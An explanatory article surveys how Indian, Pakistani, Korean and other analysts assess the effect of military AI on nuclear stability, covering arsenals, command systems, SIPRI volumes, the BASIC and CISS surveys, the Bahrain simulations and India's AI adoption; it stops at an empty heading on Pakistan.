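# Regional expert assessments of AI and nuclear risk in South Asia and on the Korean peninsula

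## Nuclear forces, command systems and the AI applied to them

Artificial intelligence (AI) affects nuclear strategy through the tools that armed forces use to find targets, warn of attack, advise commanders and steer weapons. Since about 2018, analysts in India, Pakistan, South Korea and nearby countries have asked whether these tools make nuclear war in their regions more likely. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gathered much of the early work in two collections of essays, one on East Asia in October 2019 and one on South Asia in April 2020. Both assess AI by its effect on *strategic stability*. In the South Asian collection, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Topychkanov (2020) defines the term as a situation in which each country trusts that no adversary can undermine its nuclear deterrent, meaning its ability to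 discourage attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Not all regional analysts accept this definition.

### The nuclear rivalries

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and share a long, contested border. Their worst fighting in decades came in May 2025, when India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the latest SIPRI Yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) judge that those bases have nuclear missions. They add that both governments took deliberate steps to keep the conflict conventional.

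India also plans against China, and the weapons it builds to deter China alarm Pakistan. A writer for South Asian Voices (2026), an online magazine on the region's security, describes a "strategic chain" linking the three countries. Some Indian authors object to "South Asia" as a frame for nuclear questions because it leaves China out.

On the Korean peninsula, North Korea faces South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, and the United States, which has promised to defend it.

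| State | Stockpile, January 2025 | Stockpile, January 2026 | Deployed, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 180 | 190 | perhaps 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | none |
| China | 600 | 620 | perhaps 34 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | none |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,770 |

Kristensen and Korda estimated these figures from visible forces and from the plutonium and enriched uranium each state has probably produced. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces; the rest are in storage. North Korea may have enough fissile material for at least 90 warheads. The United States has another 1,342 retired warheads, which brings its total to 5,042.

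India's government summarised its doctrine in January 2003 as a credible minimum deterrent, no first use, and massive retaliation against any nuclear attack. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, points out that the no-first-use pledge has an exception for a major biological or chemical attack, to which India keeps the option of a nuclear reply. Pakistan has made no such pledge. Its doctrine centres on India, and it counts on nuclear weapons to offset India's larger conventional forces, partly through the Nasr, a missile with a range of only 70 kilometres.

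China promises never to use nuclear weapons first and says it keeps its arsenal at the minimum its security requires. It is also filling new missile silos and building a warning system that could let it launch before incoming missiles land. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law permits first use, for instance if its leadership is attacked. The country revised its constitution in March 2026 and published the text that November. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the revised text strengthens Kim Jong Un's authority over the nuclear forces, and *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) says the revisions codify the country's claim to be a "responsible" nuclear state. The United States reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first against a broad range of threats.

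### First strikes, second strikes and what lies between

A *first strike* is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces or leadership before the opponent can launch a nuclear attack. The term is narrower than first use. A single Pakistani Nasr fired at an Indian armoured column would be first use but not a first strike, because it would leave India's arsenal untouched. An Indian salvo against every known Pakistani launcher and command post would be an attempted first strike.

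*Second-strike capability* is the ability to absorb such an attack and still retaliate. Submarines are the usual example because an opponent would have to find them before it could destroy them. India operates three submarines built to carry nuclear ballistic missiles, and one of them may now go on occasional patrols with about a dozen warheads. Pakistan is still developing its sea-based missile, so it depends on aircraft and on land-based missiles that it can move and hide.

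*Counterforce* means aiming at the opponent's nuclear weapons and command systems instead of its cities. The weapon used can be conventional, such as a precise non-nuclear missile aimed at a truck-mounted launcher. Counterforce requires fewer missiles when each carries several independently aimed warheads, because one missile can then threaten several targets. Kristensen and Korda estimate that India's Agni-V can carry up to three warheads.

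*Dual-capable* weapons can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea all field dual-capable missiles. China's DF-26 is one, and a country that detects it in flight cannot tell which warhead it carries. An attacker that bombs DF-26 launchers to protect its ships may also unintentionally destroy part of China's nuclear deterrent.

Under *extended deterrence*, a nuclear-armed state promises to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The United States has made this promise to South Korea, so it could respond to a North Korean attack on Seoul with nuclear weapons.

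### From sensor to order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers the people, procedures, sensors and links through which leaders learn of an attack, decide what to do and send or withhold orders. AI could be used at every step. AI is a wide set of techniques that let computers solve problems that once only human thought could solve. Most of the relevant ones are forms of machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. When analysts wrote the first regional assessments, between 2018 and 2020, they were mostly thinking of systems trained for one task, such as picking out vehicles in a photograph. As of 2026, general-purpose models can read text and images, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and US national laboratories use OpenAI's models in nuclear stockpile work.

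The chain starts with **sensors**: satellites, radars, sonar, drones and intercepted signals. They produce more data than people can look through. Image analysis software can help by comparing satellite pictures of a missile garrison from one day to the next and marking what has moved. Target recognition also labels the object, distinguishing a missile launcher from a fuel truck. Air defence systems such as the American Patriot have used automatic target recognition for decades, but machine learning widens the range of objects and conditions it can handle.

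**Warning** comes next, when a detection becomes an alert. The US Defense Department believes that China's infrared satellites can spot an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command centre three to four minutes later. Ground radars can then confirm it. Russia and the United States also require two independent kinds of sensor to agree, because either kind can be wrong. AI could help by combining data from the two kinds of sensor or by predicting where a manoeuvring missile will go. China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on predicting the course of hypersonic gliders, which change direction in flight. AI could also do harm, because a model may label an unfamiliar pattern with unwarranted confidence.

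At the **assessment** stage, officers work out whether an alert reflects an attack, a test or a fault and, if it is an attack, what the target is. In SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer (2025) group the software that could help by function. Descriptive systems organise what is known, predictive systems estimate what will happen, and prescriptive systems recommend a response. Prediction is reliable when physics determines the answer, such as where a ballistic missile will land. It is much less reliable for intentions, and a leader in a crisis may need to know the intention behind a launch.

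Very few people can authorise nuclear use. In India, only the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, can do so. An Executive Council under the national security advisor advises it and carries out its directives. The US president decides alone, while China may require a collective decision. A decision-support system without launch authority can still shape these people's choices by ranking their options or leaving one out.

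The last link is the **order**, which has to reach the forces intact and from the right sender. In China it would probably go directly from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the regional joint commands. Cyberdefence protects every link but matters most here. AI can monitor network traffic for signs of intrusion, and in 2020 a branch of China's military reportedly ordered an AI-based platform for detecting cyberthreats. However, an intruder can also corrupt the data a model relies on or disable the model when it is needed.

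AI can also improve the navigation and guidance of the weapons themselves. Saalman says, for example, that pattern recognition would help the DF-26 missile hit a moving ship. Uncrewed aircraft and submarines can use similar software to navigate when they lose contact with their operators.

Kristensen and Korda report that AI now contributes to many NC3 systems, but assume that it mainly does supporting work such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring. That assumption is reasonable, but it could be wrong, because the systems are secret and outsiders can see little of what is in service.

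### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Analysts describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promises a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, a Patriot battery in automatic mode engages incoming missiles while an operator supervises. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene once the system is running. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed, could come close to this even if a person orders its launch.

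The labels describe formal authority but give little indication of how well anyone exercises it. An officer counts as "in the loop" even with only two minutes to approve a recommendation and no way to check it. People also tend to accept a machine's output without scrutiny, which is known as *automation bias*. Chernavskikh and Palayer therefore see less danger in removing humans from the decision than in depriving them of the conditions they need to judge well.

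### AI inside nuclear systems and AI around them

Most disagreements among regional experts depend on where the AI is used. It may be inside the nuclear system, either in NC3 or in the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry the warheads, or it may be in conventional forces that have no nuclear role but can find, track, jam or destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons.

AI inside a nuclear system mainly threatens its owner's control, through false alarms, bad recommendations or corrupted orders, while AI in conventional forces threatens the other side's confidence that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher in Brussels who wrote the chapter on military applications in Topychkanov's collection, traces the latter effect to better detection, precision and speed. Nuclear-armed states protect their weapons largely by hiding them, and better detection makes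 this harder. Greater precision lets conventional missiles attack hardened launchers that once required a nuclear warhead, and greater speed leaves less time for consultation. A government that expects to lose its weapons may then feel pressure to use them early, even if AI has no part in its launch decisions.

Suppose India flies surveillance drones whose software recognises Pakistani missile launchers. Even if India's nuclear forces contained no AI and its prime minister kept full control over their use, Pakistan's commanders could conclude that their launchers were no longer safe. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions would not reassure them.

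The belief can do damage even if the drones work badly. In a 2018 report that Saalman summarises, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that AI could upset the balance between major powers by weakening the credibility of a country's retaliation, even without destroying its ability to retaliate. How far the fear is justified depends partly on the size of the arsenal. A successful counterforce strike against dispersed and hardened targets still takes a great deal of firepower, and Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large, varied arsenals to stay fairly secure. They are less confident about smaller ones, including those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

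The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so any AI in its own weapons falls on the conventional side. In July 2022, India's Department of Defence Production published a long list of military AI applications, and Saalman found that the word "nuclear" never appears in it. An analyst worried about automated launch could take some comfort from that, but one worried that Pakistan's launchers are vulnerable would look at the list's surveillance and uncrewed systems.

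## Who made the assessments and on what evidence

Outsiders can see very little of the AI in use, so the regional assessments rest heavily on their authors' judgement. Several authors have worked for the governments they write about, many meet at the same conferences, and most have only published documents as evidence.

### The SIPRI volumes

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American foundation, funded the two-year project that produced both SIPRI collections. The project examined whether machine learning and autonomy would become the focus of an arms race among nuclear-armed states, and how this would affect their calculations of strategic stability and nuclear risk. SIPRI held a workshop for each region, and the speakers turned their presentations into essays. A Euro-Atlantic volume came first. The editors thank only SIPRI colleagues for comments on the drafts.

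The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, co-hosted the East Asian workshop in Beijing on 6–7 September 2018. Experts attended from China, Japan, South Korea, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. In addition to holding panels, the workshop had small groups build scenarios in which military AI endangered strategic stability, then look for ways to reduce the danger. Lora Saalman, the American who edited the East Asian volume, reports that pre-emption in these scenarios was more likely to happen in cyberspace or another non-nuclear domain than with nuclear weapons, but she gives no scores or records of play. One American participant complained that tabletop exercises usually present events in a neat sequence, whereas events in a real crisis would overlap.

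Thirteen people wrote the volume: five Chinese, three South Koreans, two Japanese, two Russians and Saalman. None was North Korean. Some held official posts. Nishida Michiru ran the disarmament unit at Japan's foreign ministry, Arie Koichi was a lieutenant colonel in Japan's ground forces, and Liu Yangyue taught at the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. The two Japanese authors concentrated on China, Russia and the United States. Saalman found this understandable given their positions, but it left her unable to judge how far Japan had developed its own military AI.

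Two chapters deal with the Korean peninsula. Hwang Ji-Hwan, a political scientist at the University of Seoul, surveyed machine learning in North and South Korea. Su Fei, a Chinese researcher at SIPRI who had studied in Seoul, wrote about how military AI could affect the peninsula's security. The volume's other two South Korean contributors, both nuclear engineers, wrote about radioactive contamination from nuclear-powered autonomous weapons such as Russia's Poseidon. The volume's main account of nuclear risk in Korea therefore comes from a well-informed outsider, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a South Korean view.

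SIPRI launched the volume in Seoul on 24 February 2020 with the Swedish embassy. The speakers were Nishida, Saalman, Vadim Kozyulin of Russia and Hwang Il-Soon, one of the nuclear engineers. SIPRI's summary describes a discussion of AI in Russia, China, North Korea and the United States but does not mention South Korea's own programmes.

The Pathfinder Foundation, a Sri Lankan think tank, co-hosted the South Asian workshop in Colombo on 25–26 February 2019. Early on the second day, Indian aircraft bombed a target near Balakot, in Pakistan, and Pakistan retaliated from the air on 27 February. The speakers had prepared their presentations before this crisis, the most serious between India and Pakistan in years, but they had time to revise the essays, which appeared 14 months later. Topychkanov cites the crisis in his conclusion to show that both sides will fly dual-capable aircraft in combat,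 not as evidence about AI.

Eight people wrote the South Asian essays:

| Author | Country | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sanatan Kulshrestha | India | Retired rear admiral |
| Kritika Roy | India | Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, New Delhi |
| Saima Aman Sial | Pakistan | Center for International Strategic Studies, Islamabad |
| Yanitra Kumaraguru | Sri Lanka | University of Colombo; Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
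| Malinda Meegoda | Sri Lanka | Lakshman Kadirgamar Institute, Colombo |
| Dmitry Stefanovich | Russia | Russian Academy of Sciences |
| Petr Topychkanov (editor) | Russia | SIPRI |
| Maaike Verbruggen | Netherlands | Vrije Universiteit Brussel |

Only three of the eight contributors came from India or Pakistan, so when Topychkanov reports that most contributors agree, that majority could consist entirely of people from elsewhere. Sial and Topychkanov wrote the two essays on strategic stability in South Asia, while the Indian authors wrote mainly about military technology and India's programmes. None of the contributors was Chinese, although China is the rival that India's planners worry about most.

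### The regional institutes

The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) is based in Seoul and covers both regions. It is an independent non-profit with 190 members from 26 countries, many of them former or serving political, military and diplomatic leaders, according to APLN's *About Us*. The American MacArthur Foundation awarded it $1.05 million in 2020 and $250,000 in 2022 for nuclear work, according to the foundation's *Grant Search*.

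APLN's *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks* includes four briefs on military AI. Suon Choi writes on South Korea, Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi on Japan, Manpreet Sethi on the stability of deterrence, and Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat on AI inside nuclear systems. APLN's more recent *Policy Briefs* include Jingdong Yuan's study of the Chinese military and Jiang Tianjiao's paper on Chinese views of arms control. Jiang also wrote for SIPRI's East Asian volume. In APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, Sahar Khan (2026) argues that the immediate danger comes from AI in conventional forces.

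The Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS) in Islamabad, directed by a retired ambassador, is close to Pakistan's nuclear establishment. At the conference recorded in CISS's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, the chairman of Pakistan's joint chiefs of staff gave the keynote address and one of his predecessors had a session to himself. Another speaker was an arms control adviser at the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The programme included speakers from China, Russia, Europe and North America but none from India. The conference summary calls India's adoption of AI, with American help, a serious challenge to Pakistan's strategic balance.

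India's defence ministry funds the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA, now MP-IDSA). The army backs the Centre for Land Warfare Studies (CLAWS), and the air force backs the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (CAPSS, formerly CAPS). The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) is private and grew with funding from the conglomerate Reliance Industries. Topychkanov's list of early work on the subject includes a 2018 IDSA paper on AI and future warfare, and February 2019 commentaries from CLAWS and ORF on emerging technology and nuclear weapons.

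CAPSS's *Understanding Pathways to Nuclear Escalation in Southern Asia* (2024) grew out of an international working group on how nuclear wars might start. Its author chaired the group with Matthew Bunn of Harvard, and the MacArthur Foundation funded the wider research network. The foundation also supported a project on nuclear risk in Northeast Asia that APLN co-sponsored, as Jackson (2024) acknowledges. American foundations have paid for a good deal of the regional literature, which may help explain why so much of it takes nuclear risk reduction as its starting point, though it does not mean they dictated its conclusions.

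Pakistan's other institutes include the Institute of Strategic Studies Islamabad (ISSI), which the foreign ministry supports, and the Strategic Vision Institute (SVI). The SVI is formally independent, but its executive director, Naeem Salik, is a retired brigadier who once worked at the Strategic Plans Division. In South Korea, the defence ministry funds the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA), and the government also funds the Korea Institute for National Unification (KINU). The Sejong Institute and the Asan Institute for Policy Studies are private; the politician and businessman Chung Mong-joon founded Asan. Lee Sang-Hyun, a senior research fellow at Sejong, is a member of APLN.

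Official ties can improve an analyst's work. A former member of the Strategic Plans Division knows how Pakistan's nuclear planners think, and few academics do. But such a person must keep some information secret and may share the institution's view of the enemy.

The same people also appear repeatedly. Topychkanov, Stefanovich and SIPRI's Vladislav Chernavskikh all spoke at the CISS conference. Adil Sultan, who chaired one of its sessions, spent more than 14 years at the Strategic Plans Division, belongs to APLN and helped write policy proposals for a British think tank. Agreement between two institutes' papers may therefore reflect discussions among the same people more than independent research.

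### What open sources leave out

Most of the assessments are inferences from open sources: official statements, procurement notices, press reports, technical papers and other analysts' writing. These sources can show that a government wants a system, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the system works or whether anyone has connected it to nuclear forces. Sial found hardly any public literature on AI in nuclear weapon systems, in Pakistan or elsewhere. Similarly, Hwang Ji-Hwan could see research under way in both Koreas but not its military purpose.

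Authors often fill the gap with hypothetical cases. CISS's *Generative AI and Deterrence Stability* starts from an invented worst case in which AI-made messages, tailored to individual decision-makers, help cause a nuclear war. A scenario like this can reveal a possible route to disaster that nobody had considered, but it isn't evidence of how likely that route is.

Topychkanov observes that Indian and Pakistani researchers generally avoid writing about how their own country might come to use nuclear weapons or how its nuclear safety and security might fail, because readers could accuse them of exposing vulnerabilities. This probably distorts the literature. An Indian author can freely discuss Pakistani false alarms, and a Pakistani author can discuss Indian surveillance, but neither has much incentive to ask whether software could mislead their own commanders. Researchers are therefore least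 likely to examine in public the risks they are best placed to assess, those of AI inside their own country's nuclear system. A shortage of Indian papers on failures in Indian command systems is not evidence that those systems are safe.

Researchers can get around some of this reticence by asking experts in several countries about each other. In SIPRI's *South Asia's Nuclear Challenges* (2021), Indian and Pakistani experts were both concerned that AI, autonomy and hypersonic weapons would change deterrence in the region. Both groups were also interested in the knock-on effects of competition between China and the United States.

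### Two expert surveys

The British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank, ran a survey in July and August 2024 that asked about AI separately from other new technologies. The British government funded it. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia* (Repussard, Wheeler and Cervasio, 2025) reports that BASIC invited 109 specialists and 44 responded: 13 Indians, 20 Pakistanis and 11 people from outside the region. They rated how each of 11 technologies affected India and Pakistan's ability to prevent and manage crises, from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive), with 4 as neutral.

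Four of the 11 were uses of AI. In the table, the number before the slash is the average score for preventing crises and the number after it is the score for managing them.

| Use of AI | Indians | Pakistanis | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command, communications, intelligence and surveillance | 4.0 / 3.8 | 4.0 / 4.0 | 3.8 / 3.7 |
| Information warfare | 2.8 / 3.1 | 2.6 / 3.1 | 2.5 / 3.0 |
| Weapons and their effects | 3.4 / 3.3 | 2.9 / 3.2 | 2.9 / 3.5 |
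| Cyber operations | 3.1 / 3.4 | 3.1 / 3.5 | 3.4 / 3.3 |

The experts worried most about information warfare, which includes deepfakes. It was also the only technology in which Indians and Pakistanis each thought the other country was ahead. Ratings of AI for command and surveillance were close to neutral, even among Pakistanis. That is surprising, because a common argument in the essays is that AI surveillance could expose hidden missiles. But the category is very broad, covering early warning and communications as well as the search for launchers, and a respondent who saw benefits in some of these uses and dangers in others might well have chosen a neutral 4. The question was also about crises in general, not about whether nuclear forces would survive an attack.

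Repussard and colleagues stress that Pakistanis were more pessimistic than Indians overall, and suspect that experts rate technologies more favorably when their own country leads in them. The scores support this for hypersonic cruise missiles, which Indians rated 3.6 for crisis prevention and Pakistanis 2.3. The AI scores support it much less. The two groups' averages differ by half a point on AI in weapons and crisis prevention, and by no more than 0.2 on the other AI ratings.

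These numbers are all imprecise. BASIC already knew many of the respondents, and it told them to skip technologies they did not understand, so some averages may rest on fewer than 13 Indian answers. The report's text also conflicts with its scores in places. For example, it describes AI for information warfare as worse for managing crises than for preventing them, but all three groups scored it as worse for preventing them.

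CISS surveyed only Pakistanis, a year after the fighting of May 2025. *Marka-e-Haq* (Khan, Mir and Abbas, 2026), titled after Pakistan's name for that conflict, reports the views of 59 respondents chosen for their expertise: 26 in nuclear strategy, 16 in diplomacy and policy, 10 in emerging technologies and 7 in conventional military affairs. More than 83% called emerging technologies moderately or strongly destabilising, and about 8% called them stabilising. When asked how the technologies cause instability, 64% chose ambiguity about whether an action is an escalation, 59% shorter decision times, 44% better targeting and surveillance, and only 27% the risks of autonomous systems.

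The 83% figure does not measure concern about AI alone, because the question combined AI with cyber operations, surveillance systems, autonomous platforms and drones. India and Pakistan had just used drones against each other on a large scale, and someone alarmed by drones but indifferent to AI would have given the same answer as someone alarmed by both. The figure also cannot be compared with BASIC's near-neutral score for AI in surveillance, because the questions, the respondents and the state of relations between the two countries all differed.

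Khan and colleagues go further and call reduced decision time the "primary escalation driver". Their evidence is that 31% of the respondents who chose it also rated the risk of a major crisis within two years as high, compared with 17% of those who did not. In a sample of 59, those percentages are about 11 people out of 35 and 4 out of 24, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Even a larger difference would show only that people who hold one opinion tend to hold the other. Khan and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section that the findings are indicative and do not prove causes. Every respondent also agreed that populism in India raises the risk of escalation, which suggests that the group was fairly uniform. The survey is useful evidence of what Pakistan's strategic community believes, which is what CISS set out to measure.

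### The Bahrain simulations

In February 2026, BASIC brought Indians and Pakistanis to Bahrain for two simulated nuclear crises, again with British government funding. Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues (2026) explain the design in *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach*. Two fictional states, Yellow and Purple, stood in for India and Pakistan. An explosion in Yellow's capital in August 2028 killed many civilians, and two weeks later Yellow bombed an alleged terrorist camp in Purple. From that point, the participants played heads of government, ministers, diplomats and military officers.

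Each side could take up to six diplomatic, informational, military or economic actions in each of four rounds, and BASIC staff decided the outcomes. The players did not know which round would be the last. They could telephone the other side's military operations chief, but the organisers prevented outside powers from stepping in to end the crisis. In the first simulation, Indians played Yellow and Pakistanis played Purple. They swapped for the second, to see whether playing the adversary would help them understand it better.

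Both simulated crises escalated. Each team saw its own moves as limited and defensive and the other's as aggression. In one simulation, Yellow fired dual-capable missiles in the opening round at an air base that housed Purple's nuclear-capable aircraft. The first simulation ended with no prospect of a ceasefire. The second came closer to nuclear use and involved more telephone calls, but it ended in a tentative ceasefire once players began to fear losing control of events more than they feared the enemy. Swapping sides did not help, because participants played the adversary as the hostile state they already believed it to be.

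Observers could watch people make decisions under pressure, which essays and questionnaires don't allow. But the players were not current leaders. The two runs ended differently, and two are too few to show whether the cause was the change of roles, the greater use of the telephone or the people taking part. Wheeler and colleagues also told the Yellow team that it had already attacked, and some participants objected to this.

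The design of the simulations limits their value as evidence about AI. The two were designed to differ only in who played which state, so they do not compare crises with and without AI. The organisers also ruled out accidents, which are one of the main ways a faulty warning or targeting system might start a war. The players did show that Indian and Pakistani experts can misread each other badly enough to approach nuclear use without being misled by a machine.

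## How far India and Pakistan have adopted military AI

In April 2020, when SIPRI published its South Asian essays, neither India nor Pakistan had much military AI in service. Topychkanov called their progress modest and ranked both well behind the United States, Russia and China. Partly for this reason, the volume concluded that AI was unlikely to cause a nuclear war in the region in the foreseeable future. Both countries have since created new AI organisations, and India has put AI into weapons and intelligence work, so some of that reasoning may no longer hold.

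### India in 2020

India's defence ministry set up an AI Task Force in February 2018, and it reported four months later. Kritika Roy and Sanatan Kulshrestha, the Indian contributors to Topychkanov's collection, both quote its recommendation that India become "a significant power of AI in defence". The task force listed nuclear warfare among the relevant fields, a change of tone from 1988, when India warned the Conference on Disarmament that command systems were in danger of becoming "increasingly automated". The task force wanted AI for both attack and defence and urged the government to work with start-ups. According to Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*, it also asked for 10 billion rupees (about $150 million at the time) a year for five years.

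Much of the research took place at the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR), a laboratory of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's military research agency. CAIR was developing a Command Information and Decision Support System to store, filter and display battlefield data for commanders. Another project, AINCO, produced software that takes in reports, links related events and draws inferences from them. CAIR's robots included a wall-climbing robot and a snake-like robot, and its researchers worked on recognising targets in images. Kulshrestha describes a decision-support framework that uses game theory to allocate resources. Some of this work used an older kind of AI instead of machine learning, with people writing the knowledge and rules that the software applies.

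CAIR had worked on AI for strategic systems for at least two decades, but Topychkanov noted that neither Indian author named a CAIR product directly linked to nuclear forces.

Roy expected integration to be slow, partly because a system that learns can behave in ways its developers did not foresee. Roy's example is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and US shares lost an estimated $1 trillion. India's cautious procurement procedures were the other obstacle, because they delay the entry of new military technology into service. Roy concluded that machine learning would take many years to reach "mission-critical" systems, a term that in the essay covers nuclear weapons and missiles, and would probably need another revolution in AI first.

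Roy's forecast was about pace and did not rule out eventual integration. Roy also thought simpler uses could come faster, because the armed forces could borrow the expertise Indian companies had already built in civilian AI. Kulshrestha was keener on autonomy and wanted "robotic sentinels" to guard India's borders and coast with less risk to soldiers.

### Pakistan's "fully automated" command system

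Saima Aman Sial's main example from Pakistan is the Strategic Command and Control Support System (SCCSS), which serves the National Command Centre. Official statements call it "fully automated". The original announcements describe something much more ordinary than a computer that can launch Pakistan's missiles, though a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that.

Pakistan's military used the phrase in 2012 after testing two nuclear-capable cruise missiles, the Raad in May and the Babur in September. After the Babur test, the military's spokesman said the system gave decision-makers round-the-clock awareness of all strategic forces and let them follow a missile's flight in real time, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. These functions provide information to people and do not involve choosing a target or firing a weapon.

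Feroz Hassan Khan, a former Pakistani brigadier who teaches at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes the command centre in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2019). He writes that it merges the army's, navy's and air force's separate pictures of the battlefield into one display, with data from satellites and drones. Software can do this with fixed rules, for example by taking radar tracks in a known format and plotting them on a map. Machine learning could help, for instance by spotting a launcher in drone footage, but the 2012 announcements do not mention it.

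Automated launch would also fit badly with the rest of Khan's account. Pakistan stores its warheads separately in peacetime, and Khan thinks they probably need codes that the Strategic Plans Division releases only on orders. He thinks neither country is likely to launch on warning alone, because missiles would travel only short distances and neither side's systems can guarantee accurate warning in time.

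Analysts have nevertheless given the phrase a stronger meaning as they have repeated it. Sial took it from a 2016 essay by Mansoor Ahmed and put it directly after a list of possible uses of machine learning. In his concluding chapter, Topychkanov then counted the SCCSS among systems "enabled by AI". Yet Ahmed does not mention AI in the passage Sial quotes. The AI that Sial had seen at the Strategic Plans Division controlled entry to the building through technologies such as fingerprint, retina and face recognition. On this evidence, the SCCSS is a digital command network that may or may not contain machine learning.

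### The case for expecting no AI-caused war

The reassuring conclusion in Topychkanov's collection depends on several steps, which the contributors never set out together:

1. India and Pakistan had few military applications of AI.
2. None of the known Indian projects had a clear connection to nuclear forces, and the extent of AI in Pakistan's was unknown.
3. Autonomous systems played a supporting role, and research was not advanced enough to give fully automated strategic command a decisive one soon.
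4. A technology so little used, and in such minor roles, could not cause a nuclear war.

According to the executive summary, the contributors "do not endorse the view" that AI could push India into a nuclear war with either Pakistan or China in "the foreseeable future", a period they did not define. Most also thought that AI in nuclear forces could affect strategic stability, and a majority wanted the region's governments to start reducing the risk immediately.

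This argument is weakest in assuming that limited use means little danger. In his own essay, Topychkanov counts immature surveillance and warning systems among the more immediate risks because they are prone to false alarms. A single bad warning system may put a country in serious danger even if it has adopted very little AI. Sial raises the separate problem that a government may base its nuclear posture on what it believes about the adversary's AI, whatever the adversary has actually built. Low adoption was good evidence that neither country was about to hand a launch decision to a machine, but much weaker evidence that AI could not contribute to a war in some other way.

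### India since 2020

India acted on the task force's advice by creating two bodies in February 2019. The defence minister chairs the Defence AI Council, which sets direction, and the ministry's top official for defence production chairs the Defence AI Project Agency. The Press Information Bureau's official release *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022) reports that every DRDO systems laboratory had started an AI group to add AI features to all products. The government told parliament the same day that state-owned defence companies had finished 40 of their 70 AI projects, according to India Strategic's report of the same title. These figures do not show how many of the finished projects the armed forces use.

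The Indian forces' purchases are better evidence of adoption. *AI in Modern Warfare* (Joshi, 2026), an Observer Research Foundation commentary, reports that the army acquired its first offensive drone swarm in February 2023. The drones can reportedly strike at least 50 kilometres inside enemy territory and home in on moving armoured columns, artillery and bunkers. The air force has ordered 200 AI-powered drones for swarm attacks and has software that identifies enemy aircraft and predicts what they will do.

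The army also uses AI for intelligence. Its Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System picks out the most serious threats, and an application called Trinetra combines reports into a shared picture for commanders at several levels. According to *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the army says AI aided planning and targeting in the May 2025 fighting. The army aims to integrate AI fully into its operations by 2027. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, lists command and control among the intended uses and says the plan covers "tactical and strategic levels". "Strategic" can mean nuclear in Indian military usage, but here it may refer only to higher headquarters.

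None of this shows that India uses AI in its nuclear forces. The closest public hint came in February 2026 from Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana, head of the Strategic Forces Command, which manages India's nuclear weapons. He told a summit in New Delhi that predictive AI tools had helped the army counter Chinese troops on the disputed border in December 2022, but that was a conventional confrontation.

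The government has identified only small sums for AI. The 10 billion rupees a year that the task force wanted would be about 0.13% of the 2026–27 defence budget, which Press Information Bureau's *The Defence Decade* (2026) puts at 7.85 trillion. DRDO received 268 billion rupees for 2025–26, and The Tribune's *Ensure full use of funds* reports another 5 billion for advanced projects, but AI has to share this money with quantum computing, semiconductors and other fields. According to Indian Masterminds, a DRDO fund for outside developers approved only 12 projects in three years in fields that include AI, worth 236 million rupees in total. That is about 20 million rupees each, although the government has since raised the limit for a single project from 100 million to 500 million.

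These figures understate the total because the price of a drone or a radar includes its software. More money may be coming. Bhattacharjya (2025) reports in *Defence R&D* that the defence ministry has set up a "future warfare fund" within the armed forces. According to Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026), Sarvam AI and other Indian start-ups were discussing a 3-billion-rupee military AI centre with the ministry in April 2026. Topychkanov had predicted that India would turn to private companies because they might be more efficient than the state arms industry, and the swarm purchases and these talks suggest he was right.

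Joshi still thinks India is well behind. He says it has about 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, while China has hundreds of thousands and the United States has millions. These are national totals, so they are a rough guide to military AI, and Joshi acknowledges that smaller models can sometimes do as well as large ones. He is also concerned that the army, navy and air force do not pool their data. A model trained only on army reports cannot check them against navy or air force data.

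### Pakistan since 2020

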